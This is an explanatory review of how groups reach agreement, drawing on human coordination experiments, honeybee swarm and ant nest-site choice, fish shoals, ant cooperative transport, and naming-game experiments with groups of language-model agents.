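In some trials, two members of the group saw an arrow over the right site, and the others did not know that anyone had extra information. These groups succeeded 98 per cent of the time, however small the difference between the sites, and they agreed sooner than groups without informed members. The informed students spent less time close to the crowd and drove directly to the site. Agreement still took longer when the sites were hard to tell apart, so the others did not follow blindly.

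This is strong evidence that a few well-informed members can make a group faster and more accurate, because the researchers chose which trials had informed members without the students knowing. But the two informed students had an answer, and were no more intelligent than the others. A committed minority in the name game also held to one option, and it had to be about a quarter of the group to win. The two students made up a similar share, 20 to 29 per cent of a group of seven to ten, and the others could check the option they were pushing.

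Faster decisions are often less accurate, in individuals and in some animal groups, but Coucke and colleagues found no such trade-off. Where sizes were visible but hard to compare, groups reached correct agreements sooner than wrong ones. One possible reason is that members who are confident in the right answer delay agreement on a wrong one. This does not show that a group can hurry without losing accuracy, because every trial had the same time limit and no groups were made to decide faster than others. Human groups do not always cooperate well without words. Coucke and colleagues cite a study in which ants moved a load better together than alone, while people did almost no better together.

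### Slower on hard questions

More intelligent people may also need more time for hard decisions. *Intelligent brains take longer to solve difficult problems, shows simulation study* (Seltmann, 2023) describes research on 650 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American study of brain connections. They answered reasoning questions that grew steadily harder. People with higher intelligence scores gave correct answers to the easy questions faster than people with lower scores, but took longer from about the ninth question on.

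The researchers also used brain scans to build a computer model of each person's brain. The models of high scorers took longer on difficult decisions and made fewer errors. Models with less synchrony between brain regions decided before the regions that process the evidence had finished.

The study suggests that able people might take more time to agree when the choices are hard, even if they need fewer rounds. It did not test this in groups, because the participants worked alone. In a simple matching game there is little to think about, so abler players would probably not take longer.

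### Able members and able groups

Researchers also disagree about whether groups with more intelligent members perform better. Carletti, Guarino and colleagues (2020) review the dispute in *Problem Solving*. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported that some groups do well across many different tasks, and that a single factor explains about 43 per cent of the differences in their performance. The members' average intelligence did not significantly predict this factor, which correlated instead with how well members read other people's mental states, how they shared the talking, and the proportion of women. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that the same factor was indistinguishable from the members' intelligence. A reanalysis of four main studies that year did not support a general factor.

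In a post on an LSE blog, Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis describe looking for the collective intelligence factor among 324 people in 86 groups who worked together through text chat. They first gave their four tasks to people working alone, whose results correlated with an intelligence test. When groups did the tasks, those with more intelligent members did no better, and a group that did well on one task was no more likely to do well on another. Barlow and Dennis make an exception for tasks that need no consensus, such as brainstorming, so on their account choosing the most intelligent people helps least when members have to agree.

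Task difficulty may explain some of the conflict. In Carletti and colleagues' model, a group can solve a problem if, for every topic it involves, at least one member knows enough. Suppose there are five members and five topics, and each member has the same chance of knowing enough about each topic.

| Chance that a member knows a topic | Members who can solve it alone | Groups that can solve it | Gain from the group |
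|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost none | 1% | 1 point |
| 50% | 3% | 85% | 82 points |
| 90% | 59% | nearly 100% | 41 points |

In this model, groups with more able members are always more successful. But the model defines "collective intelligence" as the gain over working alone, which increases with ability on hard problems and decreases with ability on easy ones. Two studies could therefore report opposite effects of ability while observing similar groups. The model doesn't address how groups reach agreement, because it assumes that members pool their knowledge perfectly and never argue about who is right.

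### What comes with a test score

Researchers can assign a student to a group, a network or a position with extra information, but they cannot assign intelligence, so a group of high scorers may differ from a group of low scorers in other ways that affect how quickly the members agree.

Inattention could make it look as if low ability causes errors. A bored student may do badly on a Raven test and later press the wrong button in the prisoner's dilemma. Proto and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of motivation by paying one euro for each correct answer among three puzzles chosen at random, but they still attribute errors in action to lack of care.

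Patience is another factor, because cooperation in a repeated game depends on it. The delays in these sessions lasted only minutes and the students received their money afterwards, so ordinary impatience should have mattered little, although some people may still find it harder than others to pass up an immediate gain. Temperament also seems to matter. Gill and Prowse gave personality questionnaires to 270 of their students and found that the more agreeable and emotionally stable ones also chose numbers closer to 0. The effect of test scores was about 75 per cent larger than that of personality.

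Players may also behave differently because they know how able their partners are. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players each other's test results. In the prisoner's dilemma this reduced cooperation, because high scorers trusted a partner less when they knew the partner had scored lower. In another game, two players wanted to match but each preferred a different option. When the difference between the options was small, disclosure disrupted coordination because high scorers tried to force the outcome they liked best.

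The students in Heidelberg did not know their partners' scores, but those in Arizona knew whether each partner had scored in the top or bottom half. The mixed groups in Arizona may therefore have stayed away from 0 partly because their low scorers reasoned fewer steps ahead, and partly because their high scorers expected this.

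## Animal groups choosing a direction or a home

In late spring, the queen and about half the workers of a strong honeybee colony leave the hive. Up to 10,000 bees hang in a cluster from a nearby branch while they search for a new home. They have to end up in the same place because they have only one queen, so they face a coordination game. Unlike the names in the laboratory games, the possible homes differ in quality.

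### From dances to a quorum

Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006, *American Scientist*) describe how a swarm of bees chooses a home. Several hundred bees scout while the rest keep still and save energy. A scout that finds a suitable hollow returns to the cluster and performs a *waggle dance*. She runs forward shaking her body, circles back and starts again. The angle of the run gives the direction of the site, and its duration gives the distance. Other scouts follow the dance, fly out to inspect the site and may then dance for it themselves, so a site with many dancers gains support quickly.

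Scouts dance longer for better sites. One returning from a first-rate site for the first time often performs 100 circuits or more. She dances less after each later visit and eventually stops. If each dance is 15 circuits shorter than the one before, a scout who starts with 90 circuits performs 315 in all, while one who starts with 30 performs 45. A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in total advertising, although neither bee has compared the two sites. Because of this decay, supporters of a poor site also give up without having to be persuaded.

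Decay gives good sites a chance to win even if scouts discover them late. Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, tested how well swarms choose among several sites. On Appledore Island, Maine, they offered swarms five nest boxes, four with 15 litres of space and one with 40 litres, which suits a colony much better. Scouts never found the large box first, yet nearly all the swarms chose it.

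The search can still be slow. One swarm in July 1997 needed 16 hours of dancing, spread over three days, to settle on one of 11 sites. No site dominated for the first half of that time, and then one gradually took over.

The swarm can decide before all the dancers agree. When offered two identical, excellent boxes, swarms regularly took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both. They began to prepare for flight once about 15 bees were at one of the boxes at the same time. Scouts spend most of their time at the cluster, so 15 at the box means about 150 are visiting it. The number of supporters needed to trigger a decision is called a *quorum*.

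To test this explanation, the researchers put five identical boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out among them. The four swarms took off after an average of 442 minutes, compared with 196 minutes with a single box. This is good evidence that a swarm responds to the number of bees inside a site, since both arrangements offered an attractive home and each swarm experienced both.

Scouts that sense a quorum return to the cluster and press against other bees while vibrating their wing muscles. This signal, called piping, prompts the others to warm their own flight muscles to at least 33 degrees Celsius. Warming up usually takes an hour or more, and the remaining dancers normally reach agreement during that time. The quorum therefore saves time by letting the swarm prepare to leave before the scouts all agree.

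### How a swarm breaks a tie

Recruitment and decay can leave two equally good sites with equal support. *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and colleagues, 2011) shows that scouts also stop each other's dances. A scout butts a dancer with her head and buzzes for about a fifth of a second. A single buzz rarely stops a dance at once, but the signals add up, and dancers who received them stopped about 36 seconds after the first.

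The researchers gave two honeybee swarms a choice of two identical boxes and marked the visitors to one box pink and to the other yellow. While the choice was still open, dancers received 213 stop signals from supporters of the other box and only 24 from supporters of their own. Once piping began, the scouts gave stop signals to dancers for both boxes, in proportion to the number dancing for each. Stopping all the dances at that stage probably helps bring all the scouts back to the cluster before it flies.

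A standard model, which *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* sets out, helps explain how stop signals break a tie. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and u the share committed to neither. Then

rate of change of x₁ = γu + ρux₁ − αx₁ − βx₁x₂.

The first term represents scouts who discover site 1 for themselves, the second those whom dancers recruit, and the third those who give up on it. The last represents scouts who stop supporting site 1 after receiving stop signals from supporters of site 2. The equation for site 2 has the same form. Subtracting one from the other cancels the discovery and stop-signal terms, and the lead, x₁ − x₂, grows at the rate

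ρu − α.

A small lead therefore grows only if enough scouts are uncommitted. If γ is 0.05, ρ is 1 and α is 0.2 per hour, the uncommitted share u has to be above 20 per cent. Without stop signals, a tied swarm has 41 per cent of its scouts at each site and 18 per cent uncommitted, so any lead shrinks and the tie persists. With stop signals at a rate β of 1 per hour, a tied swarm has 29 per cent at each site and 42 per cent uncommitted, so a small lead doubles about every three hours. The swarm ends up with 79 per cent of its scouts at one site and 1 per cent at the other.

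Stop signals speed up agreement in this model by taking scouts away from both sites. The site with more dancers then recruits more of the freed scouts. If scouts also silenced supporters of their own site, the larger camp would lose more members, and its lead would always shrink. According to National Geographic's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind*, the models that Seeley and colleagues tested reached consensus only when rival camps could selectively silence each other, and then they reached it rapidly.

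The researchers observed the signals but did not block them, so the evidence that the signals break ties comes from the model. But the signals were more common when there was a rival site. During the decision, 66 per cent of dancers received at least one signal when there were two boxes, compared with 26 per cent in two other swarms that had only one box.

### How large a quorum should be

*Temnothorax* ants also use a quorum to choose a nest. In a tandem run, a scout slowly leads another ant to a promising site. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* describes how scouts wait longer before recruiting to a poor site, so good sites gain visitors sooner. When enough scouts support a site, they switch to carrying nestmates there, which is much faster. A colony can choose the best available home in a few hours.

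The size of the quorum affects both speed and accuracy. Suppose scouts arrive one at a time at either of two sites, and 60 per cent go to the better one. The group chooses the first site to reach the quorum. The last row shows the result if the scouts are better judges and 80 per cent go to the better site.

| Scouts going to the better site | Quorum | Average arrivals before a decision | Chance that the better site wins |
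|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 60% | 5 | 7 | 73% |
| 60% | 15 | 24 | 86% |
| 80% | 5 | 6 | 98% |

A larger quorum gives individual mistakes more time to cancel out, but each further gain in accuracy takes more time. If better judges use the same quorum as poorer ones, they gain mostly accuracy and little speed, because a quorum of five still requires five scouts to arrive. With a smaller quorum, they can decide both sooner and more accurately than poorer judges.

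Ants adjust this trade-off to their circumstances. In 2003 Nigel Franks and colleagues reported that colonies in harsh conditions lowered their quorum, chose a nest sooner and were less discriminating. The colonies had found all the available nests before they began to move, so their mistakes came from poorer judgement rather than a shorter search. Raoufi, Hamann and Romanczuk note in *Messengers* (2024) that networks of averaging agents face a similar trade-off, with better-connected networks reaching consensus faster but less accurately.

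### A few who know the way

A shoal of fish or a flock of birds has to agree on a direction while moving, usually without time for a vote. In 2005 the biologist Iain Couzin and colleagues simulated groups in which each animal avoids getting too close to its neighbours but otherwise stays near them and moves in the same direction. A few informed animals also favour a particular direction, such as the way to food. They do not signal this knowledge, and the others cannot tell which animals have it.

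In the simulations, a small informed minority was enough to steer the group, and larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed members to reach the same accuracy. Committed players in Centola and colleagues' name game had to make up about a quarter of the group because the others already had a convention to abandon, whereas uninformed animals have no preferred direction to give up. In this respect the simulations resemble Coucke and colleagues' experiment, in which two informed students guided the rest by moving.

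Informed animals may disagree about which way to go. In Couzin's simulations, when informed members favoured similar directions, the group travelled in a direction in between. When the directions were far apart, the group chose one, usually the one that more of its informed members favoured.

A minority can still win if its members have a stronger preference. In 2011, Couzin and colleagues found that uninformed animals can prevent this. They trained some golden shiners, a small shoaling fish, to swim to a blue target and a smaller number to swim to a yellow one, a colour the fish naturally prefer. When every fish was trained, the yellow minority tended to prevail. When the researchers added untrained fish, the blue majority prevailed instead.

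The uninformed fish mostly follow the neighbours they can see, so they respond more to how many animals are moving in a direction than to how strongly each one prefers it. In Kearns and colleagues' voting experiment, where every student had a favourite colour, the side with the stronger preference usually won. Adding indifferent students might help a majority there too, but the experiment included none.

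Limited ability may even help a group stay together. Rahmani, Peruani and Romanczuk (2020), in *Flocking in complex environments*, modelled moving groups surrounded by distracting cues. Strongly limiting how much information each individual could process gave the best large-scale coordination, because it isolated the group from the distractions. But the group then responded less to cues that might matter, such as a predator. The model does not show that real animals with less attention capacity form better flocks.

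### When following is strongest

Longhorn crazy ants balance following the group with using their own knowledge when they haul food much larger than an ant. *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) describes the rule each carrier follows. An ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, whichever way the load is moving. After that, she pulls or lifts to support the load's current motion. Ants regularly let go and others take their places, so the group keeps receiving new information about the way home.

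*Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals* (Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues, 2015) combines experiments with a model of how ants carry a large food item together. A small group wanders at random, while a very large one keeps going in a nearly straight line. A single informed ant has the most influence on groups of intermediate size, which are coordinated enough to follow her but can still change direction.

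*Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) reports another experiment, which varied the size of the load and hence the number of carriers. Orderly swings from side to side appeared with about five ants, but never with one to three. The swings help a group get around obstacles, although no single ant makes them.

### Ants and people with the same load

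*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison between groups with simple members and groups with intelligent ones. Longhorn crazy ants and people had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow openings. The researchers scaled the load and the maze to each species and group size. The load fits through only if it is turned in a particular sequence, and the most obvious first move, putting the long end in first, is wrong.

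The ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or about 80, and people worked alone or in groups of six to nine or 26. Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) reports that members of some human groups could not speak or gesture, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses that hid their faces. They held the load by handles that measured how hard each person pulled. The ants also communicated mainly through forces on the load, since their scent trails were of little use in the maze.

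In *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, the blogger Marco Giancotti quotes the paper at length and gives approximate success rates, based partly on the paper's charts.

| Solver | Solved the puzzle |
|---|---|
| One ant | very rarely |
| About 7 ants | about half the time, eventually |
| About 80 ants | always, given enough attempts |
| One person | about 60% in fewer than 13 attempts |
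| People in silent groups | about 17% in fewer than 13 attempts |
| People in talking groups | about 75% in fewer than 13 attempts |

The rates for ants and people cannot be compared directly because only the human figures have a limit on attempts. On average, people did better than ants, although the best ant groups beat the worst human groups. Feinerman, whose laboratory ran the experiment, told Nautilus that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a large group of ants.

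Larger groups of ants did better because they kept moving in one direction for longer. A newly attached ant can easily turn a load carried by seven ants, but has little effect on one carried by 80. The load's steady motion acts as a short-term memory of where the group was heading, so no individual ant has to remember it. A large group that hits a wall slides along it until it finds an opening, while small groups wander back and forth and repeatedly enter dead ends. Dreyer and colleagues reproduced this difference in a simulation in which every ant followed the same simple rule.

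The silent human groups agreed quickly but often on the wrong move. The handles showed that a few people pulled first, the load went in the direction most of them favoured, and the others soon joined in. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that people preferred following the consensus to acting on their own considered opinions. The researchers suggest that members pulled towards the option they expected others to choose, even when they thought another was better. People choose Grand Central Station in Schelling's question the same way, but in the maze the obvious choice was wrong. Members of a large group may also have had a poor view of the whole maze.

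Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds discussing the puzzle before they moved. They took longer than silent groups and did better, but only about as well as an average person working alone. The best individuals did better than the talking groups, so discussion did not reliably help a group recognise and follow its most able member.

This experiment gives better evidence about working alone or together than about intelligence. Dreyer and colleagues compared ants with ants and people with people under similar conditions, but ants and people differ in much more than reasoning ability. The ants were sisters from one colony, so their interests were closely aligned, and they mistook the load for food. The people were volunteers solving a puzzle. Silence is also a much greater handicap for people, who normally coordinate by talking, than for ants, which normally coordinate by pulling. The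 experiment did not compare groups of ants that differed in individual ability, so the results cannot show how much a gain in that ability would change the time to agreement.

A later study from the same laboratory suggests that the benefit of larger groups depends on the task. Popular Science reported in August 2026 that nearly every size of ant group solved the easier mazes, while larger groups were much more efficient on harder ones. The researchers kept the load's weight per ant the same across group sizes. In simulations, a load that responded only to gravity, as if someone were tilting and shaking the maze, could get through the easier mazes. Solving the harder ones efficiently in simulation required forces that acted at different points on the load and changed every few seconds, much as they do when ants join and let go.

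## Experiments with language models: how shared conventions form

Researchers can return a language model to exactly the same situation thousands of times to see whether it chooses differently, which biologists cannot do with an ant. This lets them trace a group's agreement back to the choices of its members. Most of these experiments use the matching game or a variant of it.

### How a group acquires a preference

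In the game with ten names, Ashery and colleagues built each group from copies of a single model. Groups of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on a name by about round 15. Groups of Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced of the four models, took longer. Llama-2-70b-Chat also did worst on questions about the game, and often miscounted how many times a player had used a name. One slow model out of four is weak evidence that ability speeds up agreement, especially since the other three finished at about the same time.

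The researchers then reduced the game to two names, Q and M, and recorded what a Llama-3.1 agent chose after each possible history. After a match in its first encounter, the agent repeated the name 99.4 per cent of the time, and after a mismatch it switched to its partner's name 97.3 per cent of the time.

In the game with ten names, some names won far more often than others over many runs, which would not happen if agents treated all names alike. The favourites differed between models. The order of the names was not the cause, because the researchers shuffled the list for every agent at every encounter. The agents also did not always start with a preference. Single agents of Llama-2 and Claude chose evenly among the ten names on their first move, but their groups still had favourites. Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias*.

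In the two-name game, the bias emerged from the way agents handled conflicting experience. A Llama-3.1 agent with no memory said M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is close to an even split. Now consider an agent that has had two mismatches:

| First encounter | Second encounter | Chance of saying M next |
|---|---|---|
| Said M, met Q | Said Q, met M | 85% |
| Said Q, met M | Said M, met Q | 55% |

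The two histories are identical except that the names are swapped, so an agent that treated the names alike and said M 85 per cent of the time after the first would say it 15 per cent of the time after the second. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of saying M on the third move was 56.3 per cent, and these two histories account for nearly four-fifths of the bias towards M. Agents then encountered M more often, matched on it more often and repeated it, until the whole group used it.

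The same lean makes a convention harder for a minority to overturn when it is a name that groups tend to choose. The critical mass needed ranged from 2 per cent for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, or one committed agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent for Llama-2-70b-Chat, where even a committed majority could fail to win over the rest within 30 rounds. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama-3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and a shorter memory generally makes agents easier to sway.

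### The classical naming game

Ashery and colleagues compared their groups with a much simpler model, the *minimal naming game*. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues designed its agents to use as little processing power as possible (*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*). Agents do not track which words have worked, and they follow no strategy. Each has a list of words for one object, which starts empty. In each interaction, a randomly chosen speaker picks a word at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty, and says it to a randomly chosen hearer.

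- If the word is on the hearer's list, the interaction succeeds, and both agents delete every other word.
- If it is not, the interaction fails, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

For example, if an agent that knows "blip" and "dax" says "dax" to one that knows "dax" and "wug", both keep only "dax".

The group always reaches consensus if the game goes on long enough, because from any state there is a tiny but nonzero chance that one agent will speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time. That would leave everyone with only that word.

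How long it takes depends on how many words build up first. In a group of N agents, about N/2 different words appear, and they spread through failed interactions until each agent knows roughly √N of them. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, explain the timing from there. With about √N words on a list and N/2 in circulation, a hearer knows the speaker's word with a probability proportional to 1/√N. Before everyone can agree, each agent has to take part in at least one success. An agent takes part in only a small share of interactions, proportional to 1/N, so the wait is proportional to

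N × √N = N^(3/2) interactions.

If each agent starts with one of the same two words, surplus words don't build up, and the time to reach agreement grows as N log N. For 10,000 agents, ignoring constant factors, that is about 92,000 interactions instead of a million. Most of the delay in a large group therefore comes from eliminating surplus words.

For most of that time, the success rate stays near zero while the lists overlap more and more. Then it rises sharply. Baronchelli and colleagues found that this rise becomes steeper as groups grow. Averaging agents, by contrast, reduce their disagreement by a steady proportion in every round.

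When the classical game's words were limited to a pool of ten, its success rates closely tracked those of the language-model groups. Agreeing this quickly therefore requires very little intelligence, although the classical game does not predict which name will win when agents have a collective bias.

### Two ways to mishear a word

In the classical game, a hearer never makes a mistake about what is on its list. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) had a language model check the list instead. The prompt listed the hearer's words and asked whether to add the one it had just heard. If the model answered yes, both agents kept only that word. If it answered no, the hearer added the word to its list unless it was already there.

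The researchers varied the model's *sampling temperature*, T, which sets how random its output is. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and picks a word with probability proportional to e^(score/T). If "yes" scores one point more than "no", the model answers yes 62 per cent of the time at T = 2, 88 per cent at T = 0.5 and practically always at T = 0.05. The formula has the same form as noisy best response, with 1/T as the response precision and the model's scores in place of payoffs. The wrong answer may have the higher score, so a low temperature doesn't necessarily make the model follow payoffs more reliably.

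A hearer can make two kinds of error. It can reject a word on its list, which leaves both agents' lists unchanged, or accept a word not on its list, which makes both agents drop all their other words. De Nobili and colleagues measured the probability π that a hearer accepts a word on its list and the probability φ that it accepts one that isn't. A perfect hearer has π = 1 and φ = 0. The three models they tested, in groups of 150, behaved very differently.

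| Model | Accepts a known word (π) | Accepts a new word (φ) | Kind of listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% at T = 0.05, 55% at T = 2 | up to 50% early on at T = 2 | permissive |
| Mistral 7B | about 100% at any T | under about 15% early on, then none | nearly perfect |
| Phi-3 14B | 75% at T = 0.05, 30% at T = 2 | almost never, 3–5% at T = 2 | cautious |

When only two words are left, a small lead for one of them grows if

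3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

A hearer that never accepts new words therefore has to recognise known ones more than a third of the time. That minimum rises to two-thirds if it accepts new words half the time. For Llama at T = 2, the expression is about −0.35 early in the game, so leads tend to shrink until false acceptances become less common. Llama groups took about four times as long to agree at the highest temperature as at the lowest, while the time Mistral groups took did not depend on temperature.

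Groups of Phi-3 agents were slowest to agree at the least random setting (temperature T = 0.05), although the model recognised known words best there. Each agent's list grew to about 34 words, and the groups had still not agreed after 175,000 interactions, despite the abstract's statement that consensus is always reached. At T = 2, the lists never averaged more than four words and had shrunk to about one word after some 10,000 interactions.

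Random choice seems to have helped the group by keeping the agents' word lists short. A hearer at T = 0.05 almost never accepts a new word, so almost nothing clears its list early on, when nearly every word it hears is new. At T = 2 it accepts about one new word in 25, and each time both agents discard all their other words. By a rough calculation, these chance acceptances alone would hold the average list to about 13 words, even if no agent ever recognised a word it knew. De Nobili and colleagues also suggest that they can break a deadlock late in the game.

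This result may not generalise. When the researchers fitted a trend to groups of 50 to 150 agents, Phi-3 groups took longer on average at higher temperatures, though with wide uncertainty. The wording of the prompt could also matter a great deal. A careful reader might well answer no when asked whether to add a word that is already on the list, but the experiment counts that answer as a failure to recognise the word. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that a different question could change the rates, but they did not test one. They cite another study in which a fixed message structure made agreement up to 5.8 times faster.

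### Agreement before any negotiation

Some groups agree so fast that their members hardly have time to influence one another. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, introduced a set of tests called SILICA and ran it on twelve open-weight models small enough for one consumer graphics card. Its naming game has the same group size, number of names and memory as the one Ashery and colleagues used. A group counts as having agreed when at least 95 per cent of its last 50 interactions were matches, so agreement takes at least 50 interactions.

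Six of the twelve models reached agreement at exactly 50. Bin Tareaf had recorded each interaction for five of these, and the first twenty were all matches. Agents choosing at random from ten names would match one time in ten. These agents had all picked the first name on the list, which every agent saw in the same order.

Agents that all see the same list could agree on a name because they share a preference for it or because they all pick whatever comes first. To separate these explanations, Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own ordering of the names. Seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run, though most took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as before. The five fastest needed 75 to 129 interactions and settled on the same name as they had with a fixed list. The eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long.

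The speed thus came partly from the shared list and partly from a shared prior about the names. The test does not show exactly how much each contributed, because the shuffled version also changed how the program handled unreadable answers. It replaced them with a random name, while the original version used the first name on the list. The slower times are also uncertain because each model had only three runs.

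Every model that agreed, even with shuffled lists, did so faster than the classical naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions in Bin Tareaf's simulations. The fastest was 28 times as fast and the slowest about twice as fast. But that median is hard to reconcile with the earlier work, in which the classical game tracked Ashery and colleagues' groups. Most of those groups had agreed by round 15, or after at most 360 interactions. If the classical game took 360 interactions, the fastest shuffled groups would be about five times as fast, and Qwen2.5-7B would be slower.

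Comparing how fast two models reach agreement can mislead if it ignores the agents' shared priors. Researchers can reduce this problem by shuffling the names, as Ashery and colleagues did, and by using pools of names from which a single agent chooses evenly. The groups in Ashery and colleagues' experiments still developed a collective bias, which shows that these precautions do not make the options equivalent.

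Details irrelevant to the game also changed whether SILICA's groups agreed. Groups of Phi-3 agreed in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described each agent's character, but in none when a table gave the same description. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B never agreed in the standard version but always did when the agents had a self-interested character.

The size of the committed minority needed to overturn an established convention also differed from that in human groups, where Centola and colleagues found a threshold between 21 and 25 per cent. Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven models, and none fell in that range. Groups of two models switched at 20 per cent, and groups of the other five needed 30 per cent or more. In two further models, a minority of 40 per cent, the largest tested, failed to overturn the convention.

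### Have the models read about the game?

Language models learn from scientific literature that includes experiments on coordination. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents might be reproducing published results instead of forming their own conventions. *Data leakage* means that a model was trained on the material that researchers use to test it.

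Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules of the matching game, ten times each, and asked whether the rules resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models named a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program deletes an agent's other names after a match, as in the classical naming game, so it is trivial that the agent uses the matched name again.

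Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who designed the matching game, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* by asking models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population. Every model answered all five times that it had one opponent, as the prompt implies by describing a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2. The most capable models added that the best strategy would differ in a population.

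The models' advice would not produce a convention across a group. Suppose one pair first matches on F and another on J, and all four agents then keep their own name forever, as the advice recommends. Agents from different pairs will never match. To agree, agents have to give up names that have worked, as they did in the experiment. The deletion rule does not explain the results either, because it treats every name alike and so cannot make a group favour one name over another.

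The strongest part of the reply is that a memorised script would not predict some of the results. An agent that knows groups converge still does not know which letter they will converge on. Nor would a script predict that a committed minority can overturn an established name, or that Llama-3.1 groups abandon Q when nobody is pushing another name. SILICA provides some independent support, because whether a model could name the experiment did not predict how it behaved in any of the five games Bin Tareaf tested.

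Training can still shape the outcome without the model recalling any experiment. Barrie and Törnberg are right that testing a model on a well-known game cannot show that it would coordinate in an unfamiliar one. They suggest using a completely new game as one solution, and note that people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in some experiments.

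### Larger groups, fewer outcomes

Collective bias depends on the number of agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used the same payoffs and memory of five encounters but had agents choose between two words, such as "her" and "his". They tested eleven word pairs on four models: GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B (from the Qwen family) and Llama 3.1 70B.

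Running thousands of language models at once would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated the agents instead. An agent with two words to choose from and a memory that holds five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers calculated each model's probability of choosing either word, and the simulated agents drew their choices from these probabilities. In small groups, the results closely matched those of real language models.

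Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It could amplify a preference. Llama and GPT-4o agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that leaned further the same way.
- It could create one. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that settled on "African" more often.
- It could reverse one. Agents initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but their groups more often settled on "gay".

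The direction also depended on the model. Groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this difference, because individual agents from all four models started with almost the same leaning between the two words.

Larger groups settled on the same word more often. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose with group size from 63 to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent. Every combination of model and words that could reach consensus had a group size beyond which agents always settled on the same word. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White".

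Chance explains much of this, because it often outweighs a small bias in a small group but almost never does in a large one. Suppose each agent independently says M with a probability of 56.3 per cent, as the Llama-3.1 agents did on their third move. M then leads in a group of 24 about 73 per cent of the time, counting half of the ties. In a group of 1,000, it leads more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

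Group size affected how long agreement took as well as the outcome. Small groups often agreed within a few rounds, on whichever word got ahead first. Groups of intermediate size sometimes agreed as quickly and sometimes stayed divided for a long time, because chance and the collective bias could favor different words. As groups grew, runs that ended on the weaker word took longer, and eventually no runs ended on it. In very large groups, nearly every run took about the same time.

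A few groups never agreed. Large Llama groups stayed mixed when they chose between "less" and "more", and often when they chose between "old" and "young". For "less" and "more", calculations for very large groups showed that even a unanimous group would drift away from either word.

### Whether a predictable outcome is a convention

A convention is supposed to be arbitrary, so if every large group of a certain model ends up saying "African", it is less clear that the group has chosen anything. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for whether a shared behaviour is a norm, meant to apply to people, animals and machines. Group members must come to behave more alike. They must maintain the shared behaviour by affecting something that matters to one another, such as their scores. And repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to end in different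 behaviours.

The third test excludes cases in which social pressure always leads to the same outcome. In high-speed trading, for example, firms compete to react first to price changes, so they replaced a cable with microwave links, which cut a signal's round trip between Chicago and New York from 13 milliseconds to 8.5. No firm would pay for this without rivals, but every such market moves towards the same limit. Anagnou and Salge call this *social scaffolding*. They contrast it with sharecropping in India, where almost everyone in a village divides the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differ between similar villages.

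On their reading, the names in Ashery and colleagues' experiment pass all three tests, though they pass the third only weakly because of the collective bias. In Flint and colleagues' groups, names pass only below the threshold size. The same model choosing between the same two words can therefore have a norm in a group of 50 but only social scaffolding in a group of 50,000.

Nobody has fully run the second test, which requires removing the ways agents affect one another and seeing whether the shared behaviour disappears. Bin Tareaf came close by reversing the payoffs, so that agents gained by mismatching, and reports that this did not reverse the finding that conventions form. An agent that followed these payoffs would avoid its partners' names, so if groups still agreed, the payoffs did not sustain the agreement.

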